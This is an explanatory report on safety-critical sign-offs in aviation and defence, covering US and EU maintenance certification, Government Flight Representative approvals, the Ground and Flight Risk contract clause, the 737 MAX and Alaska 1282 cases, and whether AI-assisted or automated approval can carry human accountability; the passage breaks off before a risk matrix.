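# Who may sign for safety-critical work: human accountability and automated approval in aerospace, defence and energy

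## What is a safety-critical sign-off, and what makes someone accountable for it?

A safety-critical sign-off is a recorded decision by an authorised person to allow hazardous work, approve a document or accept a risk. Airlines, armed forces, aircraft manufacturers and power stations depend on such decisions. A mechanic signs before a repaired aircraft flies again. A government official signs before a contractor runs a military jet's engines under new instructions, and a more senior official signs when engineers cannot remove a known hazard. Regulations and contracts usually specify who may sign and what that person must know. Software can now write and check much of the material that these people sign, and some engineers have begun to ask whether it could also approve it.

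### From draft to signature

An engine run is a ground test in which technicians start an aircraft's engines and bring them up to power. Suppose a US defence contractor is modifying a four-engine military aircraft, and its test team wants to change the engine-run procedure. A procedure is a controlled written instruction for carrying out a safety-relevant task. Under the current procedure, the team runs two engines at a time. Running all four together would save half a day, so a test engineer drafts a revision.

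On 15 November 2007, technical staff in the pilots' seats of an Airbus A340-600 at the Airbus plant in Toulouse began testing its engines and brakes without chocks at the wheels, according to SKYbrary's *A346, Toulouse France, 2007*. All four engines were running at a thrust close to the limit of the parking brake, and the aircraft began to move. The technician at the controls, taken by surprise, concentrated on the brakes and did not think of reducing thrust, and the aircraft hit a blast wall thirteen seconds later, according to the accident archive BAAA. The crew had also turned the nose wheel sharply to steer clear, which made the brakes less effective, FlightGlobal reported. The crash wrecked the aircraft and injured all nine people aboard, four of them seriously.

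The engineer's draft therefore has to cover chocks, the holding power of the brakes, and who reduces thrust if the aircraft creeps. Colleagues check the figures and a manager endorses the text. It then goes to the Government Flight Representative (GFR), the appointed US official who approves a defence contractor's flights, crewmembers and aircraft procedures. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which oversees contractors for the US military, sets the rules for this approval in *Aircraft Operations* (2026). The GFR makes the final decision, and the contractor may not use the revision until the GFR has approved it. Suppose the GFR returns the first draft because it states that chocks "should" be in place, then signs an approval letter for a second draft that changes "should" to "must".

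### Procedures, finished work and remaining risk

That letter approves a procedure for every future run at the site until someone revises the text. When signing it, the GFR judges whether a competent crew following the steps would be safe enough, without considering any particular run.

Releasing completed work is a separate sign-off. After a team replaces a fuel pump and runs the engines to test it, an authorised person certifies that the team did the work on this aircraft, followed the approved instructions and got results within the limits. A sound procedure does not justify release if the team did not follow it, and at Toulouse the crew ran the test outside the established procedures. Release also differs from a customer's acceptance of delivery. When an official signs the receiving report for a new military aircraft, the government takes title and authorises payment, but DCMA warns its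 staff that the contractor's duty to follow the flight and ground rules does not automatically end then.

Some hazards remain whatever the wording. The chocks may hold at full thrust on dry concrete but might slip on ice, and the programme may need engine runs in January. Going ahead then requires a risk acceptance, a formal decision by a designated official to proceed with a known remaining hazard. In US defence acquisition, the official's rank has depended on the size of the risk. An interim Defense Department instruction of November 2013, quoted in slides from NDIA (2014), a defence industry association, let the program manager accept low and medium risks. Serious risks required acceptance by the program executive officer, and high risks by the acquisition executive of the military department or agency. Under the safety standard MIL-STD-882E, which AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and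 document* reproduces, a representative of the system's users must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. If mishap reports later show that a hazard is worse or milder than people believed, the revised risk goes back for acceptance.

These decisions require different things from the signer. The GFR needs to understand engine runs in general, while the person releasing the work needs to know the state of one aircraft. An official accepting a risk may know less engineering than either, but must have the standing to weigh the programme's needs against the risk of injuring someone. A tool that checks procedures very well might not help that official at all.

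### What the signature does

The United Nations guide to the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a template for national statutes, gives a signature two basic functions: it shows who wrote a document, and it confirms that this person approved the content. The form of the signature matters little, and some countries may accept a stamp, a perforation or a printed letterhead for certain sales contracts. Signing does not by itself make an electronic document valid, because other law determines validity. A computer can produce a stamp as easily as a clerk can, so putting a mark on an approval letter is not the difficult part of automating approval.

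A safety-critical sign-off must record a judgement by someone competent to make it, and rank alone does not make someone competent. For example, the commander of a DCMA contract office normally signs the qualifications of that office's aircrew, but a commander who is not a rated officer (a qualified military aviator) needs an endorsement from the head of the agency's aircraft operations command or the head's designee.

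The signature also changes what the contractor may legally do. The contract forbids the four-engine run until the GFR signs and permits it afterwards, although nothing about the aircraft has changed. Anyone with doubts can see from the letter whose decision it was. The GFR must keep the record of approval for three years so that, after an accident, investigators can establish which decision was in force, who made it and when. An electronic signature serves all these purposes as well as an ink one.

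### Responsible, accountable, liable

People use "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" interchangeably, which causes trouble in hazardous work. A person is responsible for a task if it is their job to do it. A person or organisation is accountable for a decision if they must answer to an authority for it and can be sanctioned for it. Whoever must pay for the damage, or bear some other legal penalty, is liable.

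Let the new procedure go wrong. A technician forgets the chocks, the aircraft rolls into a hangar door, and the repair costs $5 million. The technician was responsible for the chocks. The contractor must answer to the government for departing from an approved procedure, and the GFR may have to explain to superiors why four-engine runs looked acceptable in the first place. Yet most of the bill may fall on none of them. Under the contract clause *Ground and Flight Risk* (2023), the government acts as its own insurer for the aircraft that the clause covers. The contractor's share of a loss is the least of three sums:

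- $200,000
- 20 percent of the aircraft's price or estimated cost
- 20 percent of the price or estimated cost of the contract or order

For a $60 million aircraft on a $100 million contract the answer is $200,000, and the government carries the other $4.8 million.

That result depends on what counts as a workmanship error, because the government's cover excludes damage from a skilled task that someone intended to do and did badly. DCMA's example is a mechanic who sets out to scrape coating off an inlet and removes too much. Missing a step in a procedure does not count, so the government would probably pay for the damage from the forgotten chocks unless another exclusion applied, such as wilful misconduct by the contractor's managers. The contracting officer decides who pays, on a recommendation from a property administrator and the GFR, the official who approved the procedure. The GFR's own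 conduct could be part of the dispute, because the contractor does not pay its usual share when government negligence caused the damage.

### An actor and a forum

A contract can move money to a party that decided nothing, as it does here, but accountability is harder to move. The definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, is precise enough to show why. For Bovens, an actor (a person or an organisation) is accountable if it must explain and justify what it did to a forum, such as a superior or a court, that can question it and judge its answers, and if it may face consequences as a result. He was writing about European Union institutions, but his definition does not depend on them.

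This definition of accountability excludes much of what is often called accountability. Publishing records is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine them, and neither is consulting people beforehand, because an actor gives account after the fact. Scholars disagree about whether sanctions are necessary, and some consider reporting and debate sufficient. Bovens requires that the actor could face consequences, including informal ones such as a ruined reputation, though the forum need not impose any. This requirement seems right for hazardous work, because an approver with nothing to lose from a careless approval would do little more than supply information when questioned.

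The GFR in the example clearly meets the definition. A superior can demand the reasons for allowing four-engine runs, reject them, and end the appointment. A court might also demand the reasons and apply a different standard. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, where one actor answers to several forums that may not agree.

Bovens also separates accountability from control. Control includes anything that steers conduct, in advance or afterwards, and accountability is the part of it that works through explanation and judgement. A sign-off provides both, because it holds the work back until someone decides and then leaves that person answerable for the decision. An interlock that keeps the engines at idle until the chocks are in place provides only control, as does a program that rejects bad procedures, however reliable it is. Bovens's later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes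 accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which a forum can hold the official to account. A program that readily explained itself would show openness, which belongs to the virtue, but a sign-off needs the mechanism.

### The organisation and the person

The actor can be a company or a person, and forums often have to choose between them. By the time the GFR signs, one engineer has drafted the change, others have corrected it and a manager has endorsed it. This makes it hard to work out who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can avoid the problem by treating the organisation as a single actor. DCMA does this with subcontractors. If one departs from the approved procedures, the GFR addresses any corrective action request to the prime contractor, the company that holds the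 main contract, and need not first find the individual at fault. A forum can also have the chief answer for everyone, or hold any one member answerable for the whole organisation. The last option is quick but usually unjust, except in small bodies such as cabinets.

Bovens finds it morally more adequate to judge individuals by what they personally did, as disciplinary tribunals judge doctors. Signatures make this practicable because each one ties a name to a decision. But they can also mislead. BAAA's probable cause for Toulouse includes industrial pressure and the lack of any system for detecting and correcting departures from procedure, neither of which a single signature explains. A forum that looked only for a name on a form might punish a technician and leave the pressure in place. Still, a named approver can be asked to explain their thinking when they approved four engines at once,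 which a company cannot do, and an approver who expects that question has a reason to read the draft.

Handing over work does not hand over the decision. A prime contractor may have a subcontractor write the engine-run procedure, but the prime must sign and endorse it as its own, and so remains answerable for it. Delegation means giving another person or body authority to decide, within limits and under supervision. DCMA does this when it passes some of its oversight of a contract to one of the armed services, and it must do so in writing. Bovens observes that in government, voters delegate authority to ministers, who delegate it to civil servants, and each delegate answers to whoever gave them that authority. A delegate must therefore be able to answer for its decisions. Whether software could do so depends partly on legal personality, which means being recognised by the law as having rights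 and duties.

### Where AI comes in

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in response to a request. An AI agent is a system that uses such a model and software tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that generative AI now produces analysis scripts, design programs and technical documentation for engineers. Such AI could easily write an engine-run procedure too. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026), researchers describe agents that work with conventional engineering solvers to generate certifiable designs. The researchers want the human engineer who submits a design to remain ultimately accountable for it.

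In AI-assisted approval, AI drafts, checks or recommends, and an authorised person decides each case. For example, the contractor's agent might write the four-engine revision, and the GFR's agent might compare it with brake data and old accident reports. The approval is AI-assisted as long as the GFR decides, even if the agents do nearly all the analysis. In automated approval, a machine's output lets the work go forward with no human decision on that case. A ten-line script that releases any revision with every box filled in is automated approval, even though it uses no AI.

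People can also authorise a rule in advance and have a machine apply it to individual cases within stated limits. Under such a pre-approved rule, a person decides once for the whole class of cases, and nobody decides them individually. DCMA's manual contains a similar rule that people apply: contractors may publish administrative changes to the documents that their procedures cite without the GFR's agreement, provided they notify the GFR. Whether a change needs the GFR's agreement therefore depends on who judges if it is administrative.

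The difficult cases are those in which a person signs without deciding. If a GFR receives sixty AI-checked revisions and signs them all in four minutes, the record shows sixty AI-assisted approvals, but few of them can have involved a judgement. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* argues that placing human review around every AI contribution is a conservative response but cannot organise the whole of engineering work. It proposes an explicit rule for each unit of work, setting out how AI takes part and which form of assurance applies, and reserves authorised human judgement for the places where it is the right way to accept a result. The GFR would then have fewer revisions to sign, but someone would still have to decide which ones needed a signature and be accountable for that decision.

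## Who must sign in civil aviation?

Aviation regulators have long required a signature for nearly all maintenance work. In the United States, nobody may operate an aircraft after maintenance until an authorised person has approved its return to service and the maintenance record contains the required entry. This rule is section 91.407 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Operation after maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, or alteration* (eCFR).

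### One fuel pump in Ohio

When a repair station certificated by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaces a fuel pump on a privately owned business jet, the worker who fits the pump may hold no certificate. Section 43.3, in eCFR's *Persons authorized to perform maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alterations*, allows an uncertificated person to do the job under the supervision of a certificated mechanic or repairman. The supervisor must personally watch enough of the work to be sure it is done properly, and must be readily available in person for questions. A few jobs do not count as maintenance, so nobody has to release the aircraft afterwards. One example is a pilot updating an avionics database from the flight deck, without tools and without taking the unit apart.

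Approving work requires more authority than doing it. Under section 43.7, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Persons authorized to approve aircraft, airframes, aircraft engines, propellers, appliances*, only the head of the FAA and those the section lists, including mechanics, repair stations, manufacturers and air carriers, may approve a return to service. Several of these are companies, which the regulations define as "persons", but a company needs somebody to sign for it. eCFR's *Personnel authorized to approve an article for return to service* requires a repair station inside the United States to ensure that each person it authorises to approve work holds a suitable mechanic's or repairman's certificate.

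Part 65 sets the conditions for those certificates. An applicant for a mechanic certificate must be at least 18, know English, and pass written, oral and practical tests. The applicant also needs either a graduation certificate from an approved school or practical experience, which must total 18 months for airframes or engines alone, or 30 months for both. According to eCFR, a certificated mechanic who has never satisfactorily performed a kind of work may not approve it without first showing the ability to do it, either to the FAA or under the direct supervision of a qualified colleague. Syfert's *Repairman certificate*, a copy of section 65.103, restricts repairmen more tightly, to duties for the employer who recommended them and to operations whose current instructions they understand.

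Once the pump is in and tested, someone makes the record entry. Section 43.9, in eCFR's *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records*, calls for these items:

- a description of the work
- the date of completion
- the name of whoever did it, if that was not the approver
- the approver's signature, certificate number and kind of certificate

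The signature on a maintenance entry is itself the approval, and it covers only the work performed. A mechanic's signature for work on a pump, for example, is not evidence that anyone checked the tyres. Airlines keep their records under separate rules, but a certificated mechanic or repairman still signs the release on the airline's behalf.

A refusal to approve an aircraft can also require a signature. eCFR's *Content, form, and disposition of records for inspections* requires the person "approving or disapproving" the aircraft after an inspection covered by section 43.11 to sign with the same certificate details, so an owner cannot later claim that no decision was made.

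Until November 2025, section 43.12 prohibited people from falsifying these records. The FAA then replaced it with a single prohibition, in sections 3.403 and 3.405, that covers most of its aviation rules (FAA, *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements*, 2025). Anyone who makes an intentionally false statement, or knowingly omits a material fact, can lose any FAA certificate they hold or face a civil penalty. This applies to a mechanic who signs for a leak test knowing that it never took place.

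The FAA found it harder to decide how to treat honest mistakes. Its first proposal would have prohibited material incorrect statements whether or not the person knew they were wrong. Airlines, pilots and repair companies objected that this would punish honest errors and make people reluctant to report safety problems. Under the final rule, the FAA can respond to an innocent error only by acting against the certificate or other approval it granted based on that error. It can still pursue careless work under its separate performance rules. This seems the right compromise, because mechanics will probably report fewer mistakes if they fear losing their certificates over each one.

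### The same pump in Hamburg

In the European Union, the same job would fall under Part-145, the rules for maintenance organisations. The person who releases the jet there needs both a suitable licence and an authorisation from their organisation, according to a policy paper by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2023). These certifying staff certify maintenance they performed or verified by issuing a certificate of release to service. A public authority grants the licence, but the employer can withdraw its own authorisation. A US mechanic, by contrast, can release a privately owned aircraft with only the federal certificate.

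A 2021 amendment to the EU rules made explicit who must check the work. Sofema Aviation Services' *Considerations Related to Forthcoming Changes to EASA Part 145.A.50* quotes the amended text, under which certifying staff issue the certificate when "that certifying staff has verified" the work. The United Kingdom left the EU before the amendment and kept the older wording. In UK CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance* (2025), staff issue the certificate "when it has been verified" that the organisation has done the work properly, with no mention of who verifies it. Under the British wording, a signer could apparently rely on a colleague's check, or conceivably on a program's, which is harder to reconcile with the EU wording. It is uncertain how literally an inspector would read either version, since nobody can personally examine every fastener after a long overhaul.

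Unlike section 43.9, the British text requires that there be no known non-compliance that endangers flight safety. Staff must also report new defects to whoever is responsible for the aircraft. The scope is otherwise similar. The standard statement in the UK CAA's *AMC 145.A.50(b) Certification of maintenance* declares the aircraft ready only "in respect to that work", and should identify the person who issued the release.

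### The manager and the executive

If the Ohio pump leaks because four mechanics were doing the work of eight, the mechanic who signed must explain why the leak test looked satisfactory, but someone else must explain why there were too few mechanics.

A US repair station designates an employee as its accountable manager. eCFR's *Repair Stations* makes this person responsible for, and gives them authority over, all the station's operations under Part 145, including whether its people follow the regulations. The accountable manager is also the FAA's main contact. EU rules emphasise money, requiring the accountable manager to have the corporate authority to ensure that the organisation can finance its maintenance and carry it out to the required standard. Neither manager has to be able to release an aircraft.

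14 CFR Part 5 requires an airline to have an accountable executive and a safety management system, which is a company-wide process for finding and controlling hazards. The executive must have final authority over operations, control the money and staff, and keep ultimate responsibility for safety performance. The executive also signs the company's safety policy and reviews how well the system works. Signing for maintenance work, such as work on a fuel pump, still requires the right certificate, and the mechanic who signs for it has no authority to hire more mechanics.

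A 2024 rule extended Part 5 to charter and air-tour operators and to many manufacturers, and gave Boeing until 2027 to comply, according to *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the final report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, on an accident discussed below. The rule did not add repair stations, so the Ohio company needs an accountable manager but no accountable executive.

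Sanctions are harder to apply to people in these senior roles. The FAA can revoke a mechanic's certificate, but a chief executive may not hold one, and the FAA usually acts against the company. The repair-station rules partly close this gap. If a manager materially contributed to one station losing its certificate, the FAA may refuse a certificate to another station that plans to put that person in a management position.

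### Signing on the regulator's behalf

To obtain a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, the manufacturer must show that the design meets the requirements and certify that it has done so. According to the FAA, the agency "or its designee" then separately makes the findings of compliance.

Congress allows the FAA to delegate findings of compliance to qualified private people. A designated engineering representative is an individual, either a consultant or a company's employee, who may approve engineering data in a specified field, such as structures or electrical systems. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA instead delegates to a company, which sets up a unit of its own employees to make findings for the FAA. At Boeing, one employee may therefore show that a system complies, and another may find, for the FAA, that it does.

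Delegation makes sense because company engineers usually know the design better than anyone at the FAA, and handing them routine findings frees the agency's staff for unfamiliar ones. The FAA also supervises the unit and can withdraw its authority. The weakness is that unit members answer to the FAA for their findings but depend on the manufacturer for pay and promotion. The FAA had grounds for concern at Boeing well before the 737 MAX entered service. The NTSB notes that a 2015 settlement over alleged quality and certification lapses required the company to set up an internal auditing system for its ODA unit.

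### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but during development it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far.

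An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's ODA engineers. In September 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. In one simulator session a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The committee staff found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test and did not report it.

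Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. That group's report left MCAS out, and so did the flight manuals. The officials who approved the report were qualified and had every reason to take care, but the aircraft it described was no longer the one Boeing was building. More care would have corrected this only if it had led them to ask for data that they did not know existed.

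Holding an individual to account afterwards also proved difficult. Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

Congress had responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It made several changes to delegation for large airliners:

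- Applicants must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and must keep doing so after certification.
- The FAA must approve each member of a manufacturer's ODA unit individually, where previously the manufacturer could largely choose them.
- Managers who interfere with unit members' work for the FAA can face civil penalties.
- Before delegating certain findings about critical design features, the FAA must review and validate the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

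The last of these is the most relevant to MCAS, because those ten seconds contradicted an assumption behind other people's findings. The duty to disclose matters as much, but the FAA has been slow to write it into its regulations. It proposed a rule in January 2024 and was still describing it as a proposal in September 2025. In the meantime, the new falsification rule lets the FAA act against a type certificate if it discovers after certification that an omission was material, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

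The Act kept delegation and ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 the reviewers reported that a reorganisation of the ODA unit had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against its members. The FAA approves each signer individually, but the signers still work for Boeing.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a mid exit door plug came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The plug, a panel about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, fills an opening for an optional emergency exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries and the crew landed safely. Four bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding upward. The NTSB found that all four were missing before Boeing delivered the aircraft, and that the plug had moved up by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came free.

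This was manufacturing rather than maintenance, so Boeing's own FAA-approved quality system determined who signed. The trouble began with five defective rivets beside the plug at the factory in Renton, Washington. On 6 September 2023 a contract mechanic and a contract inspector working for Spirit AeroSystems, the fuselage supplier, signed a record that the rivets had been replaced. Boeing's quality staff found, apparently by checking the metal, that someone had "just painted over" the old ones. Spirit later said the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one.

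To replace the rivets properly, Boeing had to open the plug, which meant taking out the four bolts. Its procedure required a removal record whenever anyone disturbed an installation that inspectors had already accepted. The record would have cancelled the earlier acceptance and listed the steps for restoring the plug, with the sign-offs needed from production workers and quality inspectors. A senior manager knew this. An entry from 17 September in the log Boeing used to resolve production problems reads: "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first."

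Nobody wrote a removal record for the door plug. Somebody opened it by the morning of 18 September, when the one door specialist with experience of the task was on leave, and it was closed on the evening of the 19th, when no door staff were on duty. A photograph that workers exchanged at about 18:39 that evening shows the plug shut, with no bolts in the three visible positions. On 20 September, when wall panels already covered the plug, a quality inspector signed the last step of the work order for that part of the cabin. She told investigators that her sign-off involved checking that all the steps for the rivet repair had signatures, not looking at the aircraft.

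She was right that every sign-off the system required was there. But the system required an inspection of the plug only if someone had recorded opening it, and no one had. The worker most likely to leave out the bolts was also the one least likely to know about the record, so the inspection was most likely to be missed when Boeing most needed it.

It remains unknown why nobody created the record. None of the workers who gave statements or interviews said they knew who had opened the plug, and Boeing had kept its security video for only 30 days. The NTSB could not tell whether the people involved understood that a record was necessary. It found that the procedure, which Boeing had revised 11 times in ten years, was more than 50 pages long and gave more exceptions than instructions about when to create a record. Workers were trained in a rare task only if it happened to come up. The NTSB identified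 the probable cause as failures in Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, with weak FAA surveillance as a contributing factor. FAA inspectors listed 68 alleged violations at Renton in the year to September 2023, but none specifically mentioned this procedure, although it had already featured in a series of compliance cases.

The system of removal records usually worked, but it had no means of detecting its failures. Boeing's files showed 62 openings or removals of plugs on 28 aircraft since 2018, all with the proper paperwork, though that count cannot include any that nobody recorded. After the accident, inspectors found the bolts in place on every other 737-9 they checked.

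An automated checker reading the same work order would have passed it, as the inspector did. A better one might have compared the order with the production log, where an entry for 18 September recorded that a mechanic was opening the door, and flagged the missing removal record. That would have helped the inspector, but it would have depended on somebody having typed the log entry.

Boeing has since retrained its staff, and its production system now lets only people with the extra training start a removal record. That should improve the records that people do create. Boeing's mechanical fix, designed with Spirit, is more convincing because it will work even if no one creates a record. It adds two retaining devices to the plug, along with lanyards that keep any removed bolt hanging in view. The wall panel will not fit unless the devices are engaged. Boeing expected to start installing the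 fix on new aircraft in 2026, once it had certified the design.

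## Who must sign in defence, and what does the contract attach to the signature?

Boeing's Renton factory also assembles the P-8, a US Navy patrol aircraft based on the 737. When a contractor tows an aircraft, runs its engines on the ground or test-flies it for the US military, the contract usually matters more than the FAA's certificates. It requires a Government Flight Representative (GFR) to approve the contractor's procedures, flights and crews. If the aircraft crashes and an approval was missing, the contractor may have to pay the full price of the aircraft.

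### The combined instruction

A contractor's duties come from DCMA Instruction 8210-1D, *Contractor's Flight and Ground Operations*. The Air Force, the Army, the Coast Guard and the Naval Air Systems Command also issue it under their own numbers. The contract binds the company to the edition in effect on the date of award, so a new edition does not by itself change an existing contract, and two contractors on the same airfield can work under different editions.

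Section 3 of the instruction requires the contractor to write procedures for its flight and ground operations and get the GFR's written approval of them. A change has no effect until the GFR approves it. DCMA assigns each contractor a team, usually including specialists in maintenance, safety and quality, which must review the procedures. The GFR then approves them, refuses them or approves them with conditions. DCMA requires a separate approval letter in addition to the signed cover sheet.

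The letter can cover far more text than the GFR has read. Contractors often cite company-wide documents in their procedures, and DCMA treats approval of the procedures as approval of the cited documents too. If the four-engine-run procedure cites a company manual on chocks, the GFR who signs for the procedure has also approved the manual. The contractor must make the cited documents readily available, but the GFR still has to read them to know what the approval covers.

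Some military aircraft fall outside this system. DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 28*, a memorandum that rewrote part of the US Defense Department's contracting rules from February 2026, exempts aircraft derived from commercial designs that keep an FAA airworthiness certificate. The exemption applies only if an FAA-certificated repair station does the work and the contract does not require the contractor's crews to fly. The Ohio repair station could therefore replace a fuel pump on a military version of the same business jet without a GFR.

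### A pilot with an appointment letter

Under the combined instruction, a GFR must be either a rated military officer or a government civilian in an aviation position, and must hold a delegation from an approving authority. At DCMA, the commander of the local contract management office signs the appointment letter. The commander needs a documented agreement to appoint someone from another organisation.

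A contract that involves no flying can have a ground GFR instead, who may approve ground and safety procedures but not flight procedures, flights or crews. DCMA requires a ground GFR to be a military aircraft maintenance officer, a senior enlisted maintainer, or a civilian government employee who used to be a maintenance officer or enlisted maintainer. Ground GFRs need different experience from other GFRs because they make different decisions. Someone who has spent twenty years towing aircraft and running their engines may be a better judge of a chocks procedure than a pilot.

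Both kinds of GFR take an introductory course and two residential ones, then a two-day online refresher every five years. They also study the contracts and procedures they will oversee, interview the contracting officer and their own commander, and join an inspection or survey to practise auditing and interviewing. DCMA's manual is inconsistent about when new GFRs must finish this practical training. One paragraph lets them take up their appointments first, while another requires them to finish it beforehand.

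DCMA also allows one person to serve as a GFR at no more than six contractor facilities, and as the primary GFR at no more than four of them. A site counts as "resident" only if the GFR can spend at least one day a week there on average.

Software could not satisfy these rules, although none of them explicitly bans it. A program might pass the written part of a course, but it cannot be a rated officer or a civil servant. An office also cannot avoid the rules by issuing approvals in the GFR's name without the GFR's decision, because the contract recognises only approval by a GFR whom the government has authorised under the combined instruction.

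### An approval worth $79.8 million

The March 2023 version of *Ground and Flight Risk*, the clause that makes the government its own insurer, remains in use. DoD's memorandum replaced the surrounding rules but kept the clause, pending a permanent rewrite. According to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), the department will put the rewritten rules through public notice and comment before making them final. Older contracts may contain a 2010 version with somewhat different terms.

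The government saves money by not paying for commercial insurance through its contracts. In return, it requires contractors to follow the combined instruction, much as an insurer might require a factory to have sprinklers. For flights, the government bears the risk of loss only if the GFR has approved both the flight and the crewmembers in writing beforehand.

Suppose a contractor has a $50 million contract to modify an $80 million aircraft, and the aircraft crashes on a test flight and is beyond repair. If the GFR approved the flight and the crew, and no exclusion applies, the contractor pays the least of these sums:

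- $200,000
- 20 percent of the aircraft's price, or $16 million
- 20 percent of the contract's price, or $10 million

The contractor therefore pays $200,000 and the government bears the other $79.8 million. Without the GFR's approval, the limit on liability no longer applies, and the contractor could owe the full $80 million.

For any contract worth more than $1 million, the $200,000 limit applies because it is lower than 20 percent of the contract's price, unless the aircraft is very cheap. On a $600,000 order to repaint the same aircraft, the contractor's share would fall to $120,000. The clause once set this share at $25,000, and the 2010 version raised the limit to $100,000, but even $200,000 is only a quarter of one percent of this aircraft's price. The contractor has much more money at stake in getting the approval than in flying carefully afterwards, at least where damage to the aircraft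 is concerned.

The table applies the clause to several versions of the crash.

| Circumstances of the loss | Contractor bears | Government bears |
|---|---|---|
| GFR approved the flight and all the crew | $200,000 | $79.8 million |
| GFR approved the flight but not the co-pilot | Up to $80 million | Possibly nothing |
| GFR approved both, but a workmanship error destroyed the aircraft | Up to $80 million | Possibly nothing |
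| GFR approved both, and negligence by government personnel caused the crash | Nothing | $80 million |

The exclusion for unapproved flights applies whatever the cause of the crash. If a flock of geese brought down the aircraft, the contractor would still lose its cover because the co-pilot's approval was missing. It would also have to pay claims from anyone hurt on the ground without reimbursement from the government, even if another part of the contract provided for it. The contractor may well have no insurance of its own, because it cannot charge the government for the premiums.

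Even with approval, the government does not cover losses from wilful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's senior managers, losses during most transport by road, rail or water, or any damage that insurance already covers. It also excludes workmanship errors, with some odd results. DoD counts scraping too much coating off an engine inlet as a workmanship error, but scratching the same coating with a carelessly pushed stand as an accident. A missed step is not a workmanship error either, so if someone left four bolts out of a military aircraft, as at Renton, and a panel came off on an approved test flight, the government would probably pay for most of the damage.

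The clause also defines "flight" as any flight that the GFR has approved in writing. Read literally, an unapproved flight would not be a "flight", so the exclusion for unapproved flights could never apply. A court would probably reject a reading that made the exclusion pointless, but with $79.8 million in dispute, a contractor's lawyers would have good reason to argue for it.

### Running the engines without approved procedures

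Taxi tests count as flights under the clause, but stationary engine runs apparently do not. The four-engine run therefore needs an approved procedure, but the GFR does not have to approve each run as a flight.

Suppose the test team uses its revised procedure before the GFR has approved it, and the aircraft jumps its chocks, hits a hangar wall and is destroyed. The contractor has broken the contract, because the combined instruction requires approved procedures. But *Ground and Flight Risk* has no exclusion for damage on the ground under an unapproved procedure, so unless another exclusion applied, the contractor would still pay only $200,000 for the aircraft. If the plant's director had ordered the run knowing that the GFR had refused the procedure, the government could argue wilful misconduct. That would be much harder to argue about a test engineer, because the wilful misconduct exclusion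 covers only the conduct of people who direct all or most of the company's business, its work at a site, or a major separate operation.

Before the contractor can lose its cover for later accidents, the contracting officer must find that those senior managers failed to follow the combined instruction. The officer then sends a preliminary notice with a deadline for correcting the problem, and the contractor must comply even if it disagrees. In judging whether the aircraft face unreasonable conditions, the officer considers factors such as poor fire protection in the hangar, failure to give the GFR adequate procedures, and systematic failure to follow the approved ones. The officer revokes the government's cover only if the contractor misses the deadline.

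Revocation can cost the contractor far more than a single unapproved flight, because the contractor would then carry the entire risk for the aircraft named in the notice, whether or not anyone flew them. With ten such aircraft on the ramp, that risk could total $800 million, and the contractor could not charge the government for insuring them. After the contractor reports that it has fixed the problem, the contracting officer has three days to say whether the government will resume the risk.

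The final rule, DoD's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023), removed a proposed exclusion for damage from "exposure to unreasonable conditions", which would have made the loss of cover more automatic. A contractor can therefore correct poor ground conditions before it loses cover. This seems fair, since reasonable people can disagree about whether a hangar's fire protection is adequate, whereas it is usually easy to establish whether a GFR signed for a particular flight.

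The GFR does not decide whether to revoke. If a contractor begins work without approved procedures, DCMA requires the GFR to tell the contracting officer and the GFR's commander. DCMA warns its staff that revocation is "not a step taken lightly", so a contractor that breaks the rules once and quickly corrects the problem is unlikely to face revocation.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

Even after a GFR approves the best possible procedure for a January engine run, a hazard may remain that a more senior official has to accept. MIL-STD-882E, the safety standard that the Defense Department issued in May 2012 and amended in September 2023, gives the method for deciding how senior that official must be.

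Engineers first grade the severity of the worst credible mishap. In the 2012 text, a catastrophic mishap could kill someone, cause permanent total disability, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. A marginal one could cost at least $100,000 or cause an injury that keeps someone off work, and negligible ones fall below that. Serious environmental damage can also put a mishap in the higher grades.

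The engineers then estimate how probable the mishap is over the life of an item, and read the level of risk from a matrix:

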